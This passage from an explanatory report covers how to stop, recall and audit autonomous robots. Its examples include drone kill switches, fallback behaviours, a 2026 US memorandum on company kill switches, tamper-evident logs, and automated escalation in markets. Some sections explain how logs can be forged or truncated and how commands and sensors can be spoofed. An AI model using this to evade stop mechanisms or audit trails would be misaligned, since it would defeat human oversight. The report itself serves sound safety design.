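The kill switch had its own battery and radio frequency, and it had passed a test before take-off. But its radio link was one-way, so nobody could tell during the flight whether it still worked. The team had surveyed radio reception for the flight controls but not for the kill switch. On the drone, the switch depended on several jumper wires, and the failure of any one would have disabled it. The drone carried no recorder, so the investigators could not establish exactly why the pilot lost control, though the company blamed a frequency conflict.

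Alauda had wired the switch "normally closed", so that power would still reach the flight controller if the switch failed. With "normally open" wiring, a failed switch would have cut the power and brought the drone down. Choosing between the two is the hardware version of choosing between stop commands and renewed permission. Alauda did not want a faulty switch to bring down a drone that was otherwise flying well, and it wanted time after losing the link to recover control and move people away. The AAIB concluded that cutting the power automatically as soon as the link failed would have been safer, because the drone would have fallen inside an area kept clear of people.

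The safety plan had also ignored human reaction time. If the drone was at the edge of the display area, 20 metres up and flying at the permitted 11 metres a second, someone had to operate the switch within 2.1 seconds to bring it down inside the buffer zone. After 4.8 seconds it could have hit the viewing platform. But the person with the switch had to hear from the pilot and then type a command into a laptop.

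An automatic cut-off would have removed that delay, but the drone would still have kept moving after it lost power. At 25 metres a second, the speed it reached during the display, it would have travelled another 50 metres, which is more than the width of the buffer zone. Stopping the drone within the zone therefore depended on the speed limit as well as the switch.

When every other control fails, a robot stops only when it runs out of energy. The Goodwood drone's battery lasted at most eight minutes. The AAIB also describes a 25-kilogram drone that escaped during a test in Latvia in May 2020 with enough fuel for 90 hours, or 6,300 kilometres at its speed of about 70 kilometres an hour. The escape closed the airspace around Riga's international airport, and the drone turned up in a forest 13 days later.

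### Choosing a fallback behaviour

Fallback behaviour is what a robot is set to do when it is stopped, cannot interpret its situation or is out of contact. Every common fallback is dangerous in some circumstances.

| Fallback | Where it suits | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | A drone over empty ground during a brief loss of contact | In the path of other traffic, or across an ambulance's route |
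| Return | A survey drone with a clear route home | When other aircraft have entered the route, or an enemy can follow the drone to its crew |
| Land | A drone with a low battery over a field | Over a crowd, a busy road or water |
| Disarm | A guard robot among civilians | During an attack that the robot is supposed to stop |
| Continue to a fixed point | A vehicle on a narrow road with nowhere safe to stop | When people have since moved into the route or the destination |

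Stopping in place is risky when other robots nearby are still moving. The Japan Times (2025) reported that a drone boat stalled during a U.S. Navy test off California, and another smashed into its side and vaulted over its deck while officials were dealing with a software fault. *The US Navy is spending millions on testing new drone technology* (The Independent, 2025) reports that a few weeks earlier, an autonomous boat under tow unexpectedly sped up and capsized the support boat towing it. *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* (DefenseScoop) reports that the support boat's captain ended up in the water and the Navy stopped the test early. These are press accounts, not official findings. The towing accident suggests that a crew should disconnect a robot's motors before anyone approaches it, even if it appears to have stopped.

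A robot can return home only if it can determine its position. In another case the AAIB investigated, a DJI Matrice M600 drone reverted to manual flight after an error in its satellite positioning and compass system, and it did not respond to the pilot's command to return home. By the time the pilot realised this, the drone was out of sight, and it drifted on the wind until it hit the roof of a house. Interference can affect satellite positioning and the radio link at the same time, so a robot needs at least one fallback that depends on neither.

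Landing is usually better than cutting the power, but only over suitable ground. The AAIB cites an oil-industry guide suggesting that a blunt 5-kilogram object falling about 3 metres could kill someone wearing a hard hat. In July 2020 a drone filming a fire in Shetland stopped responding and fell from 150 feet (46 metres), reportedly just missing a paramedic. A police drone that loses contact above a demonstration should fly to a landing place its crew chose beforehand, because even a gentle descent would bring its propellers down among people.

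Disarming protects bystanders but can expose the people the robot is defending. The Cipher Brief reports that armed, remotely controlled Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days in late 2025. If such robots disarmed after a few seconds without contact, attackers could jam them and walk past. The U.S. Department of Defense lists jamming and lost communications among the causes of weapon failure, but explicitly rejects minimizing the risk by never engaging targets.

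An interceptor drone could have a narrower fallback, finishing an attack its operator has already approved and then attacking nothing else. A gun on a ship may avoid the problem because its renewals can travel through a cable, which radio jamming does not affect.

A fallback that works for one robot may fail for a group. Suppose 50 drones lose contact together and return to a site where one can land every 20 seconds. The last would land after almost 17 minutes. If each had enough battery to wait for 10 minutes, only about 30 would land, and the other 20 would need somewhere else to go.

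### Stopping one robot, a group or a whole type

Stopping one robot is simplest, because the others can usually cover for it. To stop a group, the supervisor needs a single command that reaches every robot and a reply from each. If 47 out of 50 patrol vehicles confirm that they have stopped, a supervisor who relies only on stop commands can't tell whether the other three have. If the vehicles need regularly renewed permission to keep operating, the supervisor can stop sending renewals and expect those three to halt within about 11 seconds, provided their timers still work. For flying robots, a group stop should start each one's fallback behaviour, because cutting the power would make them all fall.

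Stopping every robot of one type is harder, because when engineers find a fault in its software, some of the robots may be with other units, in storage or out of contact. A military would need a register showing where each robot is and which software version it runs. Robots should also have to obtain permission each time they start, so that one that was in storage during the recall cannot go out with the faulty version. If the fault affects only one function, such as recognising a certain vehicle, commanders could disable that function and keep using the rest.

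The register should cover important parts as well as whole robots, because a recall that lists only a damaged robot would miss any parts moved from it to another. The day before the Goodwood accident, Alauda's other drone lost power and landed hard. The team moved that drone's electronic control box into the drone that flew away the next day, without inspecting the circuits inside. The AAIB could not determine whether the first accident had damaged the box, but it thought that reusing the parts might have contributed to the second.

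Repairing the software can take much longer than stopping the robots. Before the U.S. Department of Defense fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, it requires proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. It also requires tests after each change to make sure critical safety features still work. In an emergency these requirements conflict, because thorough testing delays the correction. Commanders can wait for the tests only if they can suspend the faulty weapon and have something else to use in the meantime.

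### Who should be able to stop it?

It should be easy to stop robots locally, as it is for the depot guards, and harder to stop them on a large scale. Suspending a whole type of robot could leave a city without interceptors, so that decision should belong to a senior duty officer who can consult both the engineers and the commanders who rely on the robots.

Someone with this authority must be available at all times. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* (2026) recommends that port officials get an after-hours emergency contact from operators of unmanned vessels. It also suggests discussing how operators would intervene, what happens if communications fail, and who has access to the controls. The guidance is not binding, and it excludes public vessels, such as drone boats the Navy owns and operates.

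A robot must also be able to check that a command is genuine. Senders can attach a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Each message needs a timestamp or serial number, so that nobody can record an old command and use it again. At least two people should be able to issue a stop independently, in case one cannot respond.

How strict these checks should be depends on what a false command could do. A forged renewal could keep a robot running after its supervisor had withdrawn permission, so renewals always need strong protection. A forged stop might only delay a delivery robot, so that robot could reasonably have a stop button that any passer-by can press, but the same button on an air defence gun would let an intruder disable it.

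The stop mechanism must not depend on the software it is meant to stop. A frozen program cannot process a stop command, and one that misreads the time may never detect that its permission to operate has expired. A safer design uses a separate circuit, with its own receiver, timer and power supply, to cut the current to the motors or the weapon. On an armed drone, the circuit could disable the weapon immediately and leave a simple backup controller to land the aircraft.

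The Goodwood kill switch was only partly independent of the flight controls. It had its own radio frequency and battery, but both systems sat in the same box, where the same vibration or impact could damage them. They also shared the relay that controlled the power. A separate stop needs a two-way link that reports faults during the mission, because the stop can pass a test on the ground and fail a minute later.

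### Why has the United States barred companies from disabling military AI?

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum intended to keep companies from holding this kind of stop authority over American military AI. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system their personnel depend on. The same clause covers material changes made without the government's knowledge and approval.

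The memorandum's stated purpose is to protect American troops, who must be able to rely on their equipment in a conflict. The White House also criticises earlier administrations for depending too heavily on single suppliers. The memorandum followed a public dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out use in fully autonomous weapons and in surveillance of Americans, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful.

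There is a good case for the rule whatever one thinks of that dispute. A company with a remote switch could disable a weapon during a battle because of a disagreement or a bankruptcy, and an enemy who broke into the company's network could do the same. The military would also have to send the renewals itself to robots that need renewed permission, because an ordinary outage of a company's servers could otherwise stop all of them.

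The memorandum leaves some doubt about whether a company may keep a switch that it can use only with government approval. The phrase about approval comes directly after "materially modify" and may apply only to changes. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), applies it to disabling and degrading as well. The Council on Foreign Relations also reads the clause as a ban on "kill switches" that work without the government's approval.

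On either reading, a company that discovers a dangerous fault cannot switch off the affected robots or send them a major correction on its own. It has to persuade the government to act. The clause sets no deadline for the government's answer, and the faulty robots could keep operating while the company waits. Suppose a fault causes one wrong action per 1,000 hours of operation, and 500 robots are operating at once. Together they would make one wrong action every two hours on average. If approval took six hours, they would make an average of three wrong actions before the recall began. If it took 15 minutes, the chance of at least one would be about 12%.

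The clause leaves the government free to stop its own robots. The White House requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor them and "take corrective action as needed". The military therefore needs its own stop keys, its own register of software versions and a duty officer who can act on a company's warning at any hour. It could also approve some emergency corrections in advance, such as one that only removes a faulty function. That would fit the fact sheet's requirement for "prior approval", but might not satisfy a strict reading of the memorandum.

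Agencies must seek to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to temporary exceptions. Ending a contract could leave the military with robots whose software only the company knows how to repair.

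## What must the record contain, and what makes it trustworthy?

The Goodwood drone carried no recorder, so investigators could not be sure why its pilot had lost control. Witnesses can describe even less when a robot acts in a fraction of a second. Investigators therefore need an audit trail, a time-ordered record from which outsiders can reconstruct who authorised what, what the robot sensed and what it did. The record has to survive the loss of the robot, and nobody with a reason to change it should be able to do so unnoticed.

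### What does an investigator need to know?

Suppose one of the robots guarding the fuel depot fires a net at 23:41, and the drone it catches falls 8 metres from a guard. If anyone was within 20 metres of where the drone would fall, the order required the robot to ask the duty officer before firing. An investigator wants to know who allowed the shot and what the robot knew. The sample below follows Or's suggestion to keep the proposed action, the evidence, the limits and the verdict together as the record of a single decision, and adds the people and the radio link.

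| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Order and author | Order 14, version 3, signed by the base commander at 21:35 |
| Mission limits in force | Nets only, at drones under 10 kg and below 60 m; one of four nets used this half-hour; permission ends at 00:00 |
| Human inputs | Duty officer renewed permission at 23:30; nothing since |
| Software and model versions | Control software 5.2; recognition model 11 |
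| Sensor input | Robot 3's radar: drone, score 0.97. Robot 5's camera: drone, score 0.96, height 41 m. Nearest person: 34 m from the landing point, in an image 6 seconds old |
| Options considered | Fire; follow; ask the duty officer |
| Monitor's verdict | Allow; all conditions hold |
| Intended action | Robot 3 to fire one net |
| Link state | Connected; last message 0.4 seconds earlier |
| Time | 23:41:07.2; clock error at most 0.02 seconds |
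| Result, added afterwards | Net fired at 23:41:07.5; drone on the ground at 23:41:11 |

The base commander allowed shots of this kind and the duty officer kept that permission in force, but neither allowed a shot near a person. The robot's software placed the nearest person 34 metres away because it used an old image. If the guard was jogging steadily towards the drone, he was about 18 metres from the landing point when the robot decided to fire, and a fresh image would have made it ask for permission. The fault was that the software did not limit the age of the images it used, which engineers can correct on every robot. If the robot had not recorded the image's age, an investigator might have blamed the camera or the guard.

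An empty field can also mislead, because it may mean either that no person was detected or that the camera was not working. To prevent this confusion, UN Regulation 160, which covers crash recorders in cars, requires the recorder to store sensor failures, according to the text on EUR-Lex. The software and model versions matter because investigators may want to repeat the decision with the same software. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) note in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that earlier test results may no longer describe a system once its model has changed.

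The log should include refusals as well as actions. If the planning software proposed a shot five times before the gate allowed it, a log of completed shots would omit the first four attempts.

Clocks have to agree closely enough to put events in the right order. Suppose an operator sends a fire command to a remote weapon at noon, and the weapon fires 0.3 seconds later, but its clock is half a second behind the operator's. The combined record will put the shot 0.2 seconds before the command, so a shot under human control will look autonomous.

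### Recording before acting

The robot should store every row of the sample except the last before it fires, because an explosion or a loss of power could prevent it from doing so afterwards. Database software commonly does the same, recording a planned change before making it. If the robot is then lost, investigators can tell from an entry with no result that the robot had permission and was about to act, but not whether it did.

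To guarantee this order, the gate must wait until the recorder confirms that it has stored the entry. This conflicts with the draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), which allows data to flow only from the robot to the recorder so that a faulty recorder can't disturb the robot. If the gate waits for confirmation, a full memory card could stop the robot from acting.

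Storing a short entry usually takes milliseconds, so the delay rarely matters. How the robot behaves when the recorder fails matters more. The depot robots can hold fire, but if a memory fault stopped a ship's gun from firing at a missile, the crew could die.

UN Regulation 157, as reproduced by the car-industry information service MarkLines, covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers itself on motorways. The system may start only if its recorder is working. If the recorder fails on the road, the system must immediately ask the driver to take over. Armed forces could likewise forbid the release of any robot without a working recorder, and require commanders to state in their orders whether the robot may continue if the recorder fails later.

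### What to transmit and what to keep on board

A robot can rarely transmit everything it records. A record like the sample might take 500 bytes, or 4,000 bits, which a slow link of 9,600 bits a second could carry in about 0.4 seconds. Fifteen seconds of video at 5 million bits a second would take more than two hours on the same link. The robot should therefore send the authorisation, its intended action and its position immediately, and keep the video and raw radar data on board.

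A loitering munition destroys its recorder when it strikes. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, proposes that such weapons send their pre-attack data to the control station immediately. But if jamming has cut the radio link, or the commander has ordered radio silence to hide the weapon, investigators will have only what the station stored at launch, such as the order, the software version and the permitted targets. They could establish what the weapon had permission to attack, but not why it chose a particular vehicle.

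An onboard recorder can store detailed data in a loop, overwriting the oldest, and save the latest part when something triggers it, which can preserve the seconds before an event. Flight recorders keep 17 to 25 hours of data, but car recorders may keep as little as 30 seconds, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020).

Choosing what should trigger a recording is difficult. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a paper from the car makers' and parts suppliers' associations, calls sudden braking an unreliable sign of a crash in lorries and too sensitive a trigger for data that must be kept for months. An armed robot has a better recording trigger in its gate's decision, which comes before the robot acts. Triggering on impact instead would leave shots that missed unrecorded.

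The recorder also needs enough reserve power to finish saving its data, and a casing that survives the event. Fire is a particular problem, and in February 2026 the UN working group on vehicle recorders had still not finished discussing fire-resistant storage, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

### How a tamper-evident log works

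A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect whether entries were later altered or deleted. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any amount of data into a short number called a fingerprint. The software calculates each entry's fingerprint from that entry and the previous fingerprint, so every fingerprint depends on all the entries before it.

A toy version uses three-digit fingerprints, starting from 123. To make each new fingerprint, add the entry's number to the previous fingerprint, square the sum and keep the last three digits. Suppose a depot robot fires a net at a drone 72 metres up, although the order allows nets only below 60 metres.

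| Entry | Number | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Height limit in metres | 60 | (123 + 60)² = 33,489 | 489 |
| 2. Height of the drone in metres | 72 | (489 + 72)² = 314,721 | 721 |
| 3. Nets fired | 1 | (721 + 1)² = 521,284 | 284 |

Someone now changes the drone's recorded height from 72 to 58 to make the shot look permissible. An investigator recalculates the fingerprints from the beginning and compares them with the stored ones.

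| Entry | Stored fingerprint | Recalculated fingerprint | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Height limit: 60 | 489 | 489 | Yes |
| 2. Height of the drone: 58 | 721 | (489 + 58)² = 299,209, so 209 | No |
| 3. Nets fired: 1 | 284 | (209 + 1)² = 44,100, so 100 | No |

The first mismatch shows where the alteration begins. If the forger replaces 721 with 209, entry 2 will match but entry 3 still won't. If the forger also replaces 284 with 100, the whole log will be consistent again, and the investigator can detect the forgery only if someone outside the forger's reach has kept a copy of 284.

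The toy function is also easy to defeat, since a height of 572 metres would give the same fingerprint, 721. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit number. Nobody has found two different inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. Winfield and colleagues' draft standard specifies a simpler, non-cryptographic checksum. It would catch accidental damage to a record, but someone deliberately altering the record could make the checksum match.

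### What an intact log cannot prove

Matching digital fingerprints show only that nobody has changed the log entries since the software calculated the fingerprints. If an enemy feeds a robot false satellite signals, the log will record the wrong position and the fingerprints will still match. Investigators need a second source, such as another robot's camera or the radar at a control station, to find the error.

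A log also cannot show events that the robot never recorded, so an independent count helps. If a robot left with ten nets, came back with seven and logged two shots, one shot is missing from the log. A sensor on the weapon that detects firing without relying on the robot's main software would provide the same check and record the time of each shot.

If someone deletes the end of a log, the remaining entries still match. In the toy example, removing entry 3 leaves a consistent log in which the robot never fires. Storing the latest fingerprint elsewhere again solves this. A SHA-256 fingerprint takes only 32 bytes, so the patrol vehicle that receives a new permission every second could send back its latest fingerprint each time. Someone could then delete or rewrite, without being detected, only the entries from about the last second before the vehicle lost contact. When jamming cuts robots off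 from the station, nearby robots could exchange fingerprints with each other.

Some designers would store the fingerprints in a shared ledger, such as a blockchain. Several organisations keep copies of the ledger and must agree on each addition, so no single organisation can secretly replace an old fingerprint. But reaching agreement takes time and requires a working network. Ethereum, a large public blockchain, adds a block every 12 seconds, and the patrol vehicle travels 240 metres in that time. A private ledger can be much faster, but a robot that had to wait for the ledger to update before braking would still depend on its radio link.

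Ali, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about remote computing in general in *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems*. They usually favour keeping fast safety functions on or near the machine and putting slower work, such as governance, on distant servers. A robot should therefore write to its own log and let the control station lodge fingerprints in the background. Even that may not require a ledger, since it might be enough for two organisations with different interests to keep copies.

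### Black boxes for robots and cars

Alan Winfield, a British roboticist, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed an "ethical black box" for robots in 2017, modelled on the flight recorder. Winfield and colleagues turned the idea into a draft standard for social robots, which deal directly with people. Each robot's file must name a responsible person and give contact details. The operational records can hold motor commands and actual movements, sensor readings, camera images, and a code for each decision with the reason for it. They include the time on both the robot's clock and the recorder's, which would help correct errors like the one in the remote weapon example.

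However, almost all of these operational fields are optional, including decisions and reasons, so a recorder could comply with the draft while storing little more than times and a checksum. The draft also has no field for orders or for limits on the use of force. That omission is understandable for social robots, but it makes the draft inadequate for armed ones.

A record is only part of an investigation. Witnesses can describe things the robot's sensors don't detect, such as a shouted warning. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock accident in which volunteers played the wearer of a powered exoskeleton and the witnesses. Other volunteers interviewed them and considered their testimony alongside the black box data.

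IEEE 7001, a transparency standard for autonomous systems from the engineering body IEEE, is broader. It defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users, bystanders and incident investigators. Winfield chaired the group that wrote it. A buyer can use the levels to specify how much an investigator must be able to learn from a robot, but a level does not specify the exact fields to record or who will hold the data.

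Car regulations are more concrete because manufacturers must meet them to gain approval. UN Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020). Its recorder stores events such as the system switching on or off, a request for the driver to take over, and an emergency manoeuvre. Doherty (2021), in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, says the recorder is meant to establish the cause of a crash and the status of both the automated system and the driver. The timestamps may be off by up to a second, which is acceptable when a driver has ten seconds to take over, but on an armed robot it could reverse the recorded order of a command and a shot.

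In June 2026 a UN forum adopted rules for driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A correction proposed in April 2026 would require the vehicle's recorder to store images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Images let investigators compare what was in front of the vehicle with what its software identified.

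Car crash recorders leave out some of the information a military investigator would most want. A proposed amendment to Regulation 160 excludes the vehicle's identity and location, the date and time, and any information about the user (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 02 series of amendments*, 2026). These exclusions help protect drivers' privacy, and police can usually get the facts from the scene of the crash. A drone strike may leave nobody at the scene to ask, and a recorder that followed the car rules could not show who had authorized the strike.

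### Can a sealed record prove human control?

A state could use sealed records to prove that people controlled its weapons without revealing how it fights. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, designed such a scheme for ICRAC, a group of academics who campaign for limits on military robots. They wanted a treaty to ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. The two can be physically identical, and a state could load new software as soon as inspectors left. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking each attack afterwards instead of inspecting the software beforehand.

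In one scheme, the operator and the commander each hold a personal key, and the weapon won't work without both. The console records the video the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. A "glass box", whose design is public so that all sides can trust it, calculates a fingerprint of this record and adds the time. The console immediately sends the result to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately detects the firing. If the console's recorded time is earlier than the firing and the weapon holds the console's fingerprint, the console and weapon were in contact during the attack and the command could have caused the shot.

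The state keeps the recordings, while inspectors from a treaty organisation collect only the fingerprints and times. Months later, the inspectors can ask for the recording of a particular attack and check that its fingerprint matches. Altmann suggests checking attacks at random or when something looks suspicious, such as a reaction too fast for a person or a swarm split into more groups than the state has operators to control.

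The scheme would make it hard to invent a human command after the event. It would not show that the operator had made a real decision, because someone who approved every target without looking would leave a valid record. The recorded video would at least let inspectors see how long each target was on the screen before the operator approved it. Altmann says the scheme still needs development and testing, and researchers should systematically study ways to cheat it.

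The list of fingerprints also contains times, so anyone who stole it could see how many attacks a force had made and when. Altmann is therefore probably too confident in expecting that a thief would learn nothing useful. Releasing the times to inspectors only after a delay would reduce this risk.

Even if the design is sound, states would still have to agree to the checks. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulated had no oversight. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a related idea, in which computer chips in drones would prove what software is running, and notes that a state could stop the verification at any moment, although it might hesitate if its rival could do the same.

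The treaty would prohibit most robots that act faster than their supervisors, except close-in defences such as the Phalanx. A state that kept such robots could still use the method by sealing the order and mission limits before releasing a robot, then sealing the robot's record afterwards. Inspectors could check whether the robot had stayed within limits set by a named commander, even though nobody approved each shot.

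### The Cruise robotaxi video

A complete and genuine record is of little use if the people who hold it don't share it properly. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres.

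Cruise had video of all this and met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said the company had not shown it footage of the dragging, while Cruise said it had played the full video. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video. Poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Staff who knew about the dragging did not mention it, because they expected officials to learn of it from the video. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

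A tamper-evident log alone would not have prevented this, because nobody had to alter the video. A rule that regulators receive the file itself within hours, along with a fingerprint lodged on the day of the crash, would have protected them better by letting them check that they had the whole recording. A military investigator is in the same position when relying on the unit under investigation to play selected clips.

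### Secrecy, retention and access

Armed forces have good reason to keep robot records secret, because an enemy who learned what score a target needs, or how old an image may be, could avoid or fool the robot. But when a single fingerprint covers a whole file, an inspector must see all of the file to check the fingerprint.

Engineers can solve this by fingerprinting each field separately and then fingerprinting the list of results. The state could then reveal the order and the time of an attack while keeping the radar data secret, and an inspector could still check what it had revealed. Adding a long random number to each field before fingerprinting it prevents people from guessing short fields. Without that number, anyone could find a secret time of day by fingerprinting all 86,400 possible seconds and looking for a match. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes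 proposals to use related techniques so that states can disclose treaty declarations in stages.

How long to keep data depends partly on their size. If each of the six depot robots records one camera at 5 million bits a second, a four-hour night produces 54 gigabytes, or about 20 terabytes a year. Decision records of 500 bytes, written once a second by each robot, would total only 43 megabytes a night. A force could keep the decision records for years and delete routine video after a month, unless someone has reported an incident or made a complaint. It would have to keep recordings longer under Altmann's scheme, which lets inspectors wait up to about a year before requesting them. For police robots, keeping street video for years would also create a surveillance archive, so a short limit protects the people filmed.

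No single party should control access to the records. The unit needs them quickly to correct mistakes, but it also has the most to lose from them. The manufacturer can interpret the data best, but its software may be at fault. It would be sensible for an investigator independent of both to hold a copy of the records, or at least their fingerprints, and to have software that can read the files without the manufacturer's help. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that an auditor who can only observe a system's outputs can conclude less than one who can also examine the model, its documentation and its test results.

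### Do records come too late?

A log cannot stop the shot it records, but it can reveal faults before they cause harm, because a fault often causes near misses first. Software can search the log for near misses every night. It could look for shots that the gate only just allowed, proposals repeated after a refusal, sensors that disagreed, and permissions that expired in the middle of an action.

Suppose a fault causes a near miss once in 200 hours of operation and an injury once in 10,000. Fifty robots working ten hours a night would produce two or three near misses a night and an injury every 20 nights on average. If reviewers recognise the pattern and suspend the faulty function after two nights, the chance of an injury before then is about 10%. If they review the records only once a month, it is about 78%. The benefit of recording near misses therefore depends on how quickly someone with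 the authority to act on the records reads them.

The International Civil Aviation Organization's standards require operators of aeroplanes heavier than 27 tonnes to analyse data from routine flights as well as accidents. The Cove proposes a similar system for strikes recommended by AI. Each unit would record the model, its confidence, the checks people made and any doubts about the training data. A higher formation would then pool the records and use them to revise doctrine.

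Automatic review can find only what someone has programmed it to look for. The depot robot's shot at 23:41 met every condition, so a search for narrow margins would have missed it. A program that compared each decision with images taken a few seconds later would have been more likely to catch the same fault on an earlier night, when the guard was further away.

Reviewers can also respond to a real problem with a bad remedy. After the first Patriot shootdown in 2003, commanders had crews put their launchers on standby, and the order that ended the standby led to the second shootdown. Units should test any new rule by replaying recorded incidents in a simulator before they deploy robots under it.

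## What happens when automated systems react to one another?

Two robots can each follow their orders exactly and still start a fight that neither side wanted. In the hypothetical encounter below, uncrewed patrol boats from two rival countries, A and B, are 600 metres apart in disputed water.

| Time | What happens | The rule that the boat is following |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A's boat swerves round a fishing boat and now points at B's boat | Avoid collisions |
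| 0.8 s | B's boat aims its targeting radar at A's boat | Track any vessel that turns towards you within 1 km |
| 1.6 s | A's boat jams the radar | Jam any targeting radar aimed at you |
| 2.4 s | B's boat fires at A's boat | Treat jamming from within 1 km as the start of an attack |
| 3.2 s | A's second boat fires at B's boat | Defend any friendly boat under fire |

Suppose each side's supervisor needs 8 seconds to send a command, as in the earlier ship example. Even if both supervisors react to the first swerve, their commands arrive almost 5 seconds after the second boat opens fire. A runtime monitor would not help, because neither side's boats break a rule. A's commander could have tested A's rules in a simulator, but B keeps its rules secret, so nobody could have tested the two sets together.

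Whether such an exchange grows or dies out depends on how strongly each side answers the other:

*growth per full exchange = A's response to each of B's shots × B's response to each of A's shots*

Suppose two automated systems, A and B, each fire 1.5 shots for every shot they receive. The firing then grows by a factor of 2.25 per exchange, counting one response from each side. If each response takes 0.8 seconds, five exchanges take 8 seconds, and one opening shot leads to a response of about 58 shots at the end of the fifth. If A instead fires one shot for every two it receives, the factor is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and the firing dies out, even if B changes nothing. One side can therefore end the escalation alone, but only if it holds back enough to bring the factor below 1, and an enemy could exploit that restraint.

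Two booksellers' pricing programs got into a spiral of this kind on Amazon in 2011. Michael Eisen, a biologist, found that one program set its price for a textbook about flies at 0.998 times the other's, while the other set its price at 1.27 times the first's. The price rose by about 27% per round and peaked at $23.7 million. If the first program had set its price at three-quarters of the other's, both prices would have fallen.

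### The Flash Crash of 2010

Financial trading is the best-documented precedent for automated systems reacting to one another, because exchanges record orders in detail. On 6 May 2010, major American share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. These figures come from *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the American stock market and futures regulators, the SEC and the CFTC.

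The regulators traced the fall to an investment fund that began selling 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. The fund's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second and avoid large holdings, bought some of these contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. Their trades raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

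CME, which runs the futures exchange, told the Senate Banking Committee that the price then fell 12.75 points in about half a second, as several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts. An automatic check paused futures trading for five seconds to give buyers time to return, and the price soon began to recover. But the pause did not cover individual shares, and more than 20,000 share trades took place at prices at least 60% higher or lower than a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, but armed forces have no equivalent way to undo the damage from a shell that has hit its target.

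In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. How much he contributed remains disputed, but an enemy could use a similar method in war, feeding false signals to automated defences to make them react to each other.

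### The Knight Capital failure of 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because it could not stop its own system. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had not copied a new program to one of the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones. That server still held an old routine, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that signaled when an order was complete, without retesting the routine.

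When the market opened, new orders activated the old routine, which kept trading without limit. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the server. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second.

Before any of this happened, Knight's systems had emailed staff 97 warnings containing the error "Power Peg disabled", starting at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

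After the market opened, senior staff saw unexplained holdings building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the fault while the system continued to trade. They then removed the new program from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which caused those servers to run the old routine too.

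An automatic limit would have worked much faster. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. If these built up evenly, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight's staff should have disconnected the system first and diagnosed it afterwards, but they had no written procedure for when to do this. A unit that operates robots needs such a procedure even more, because people may die if the robots behave strangely.

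### Which trading controls work?

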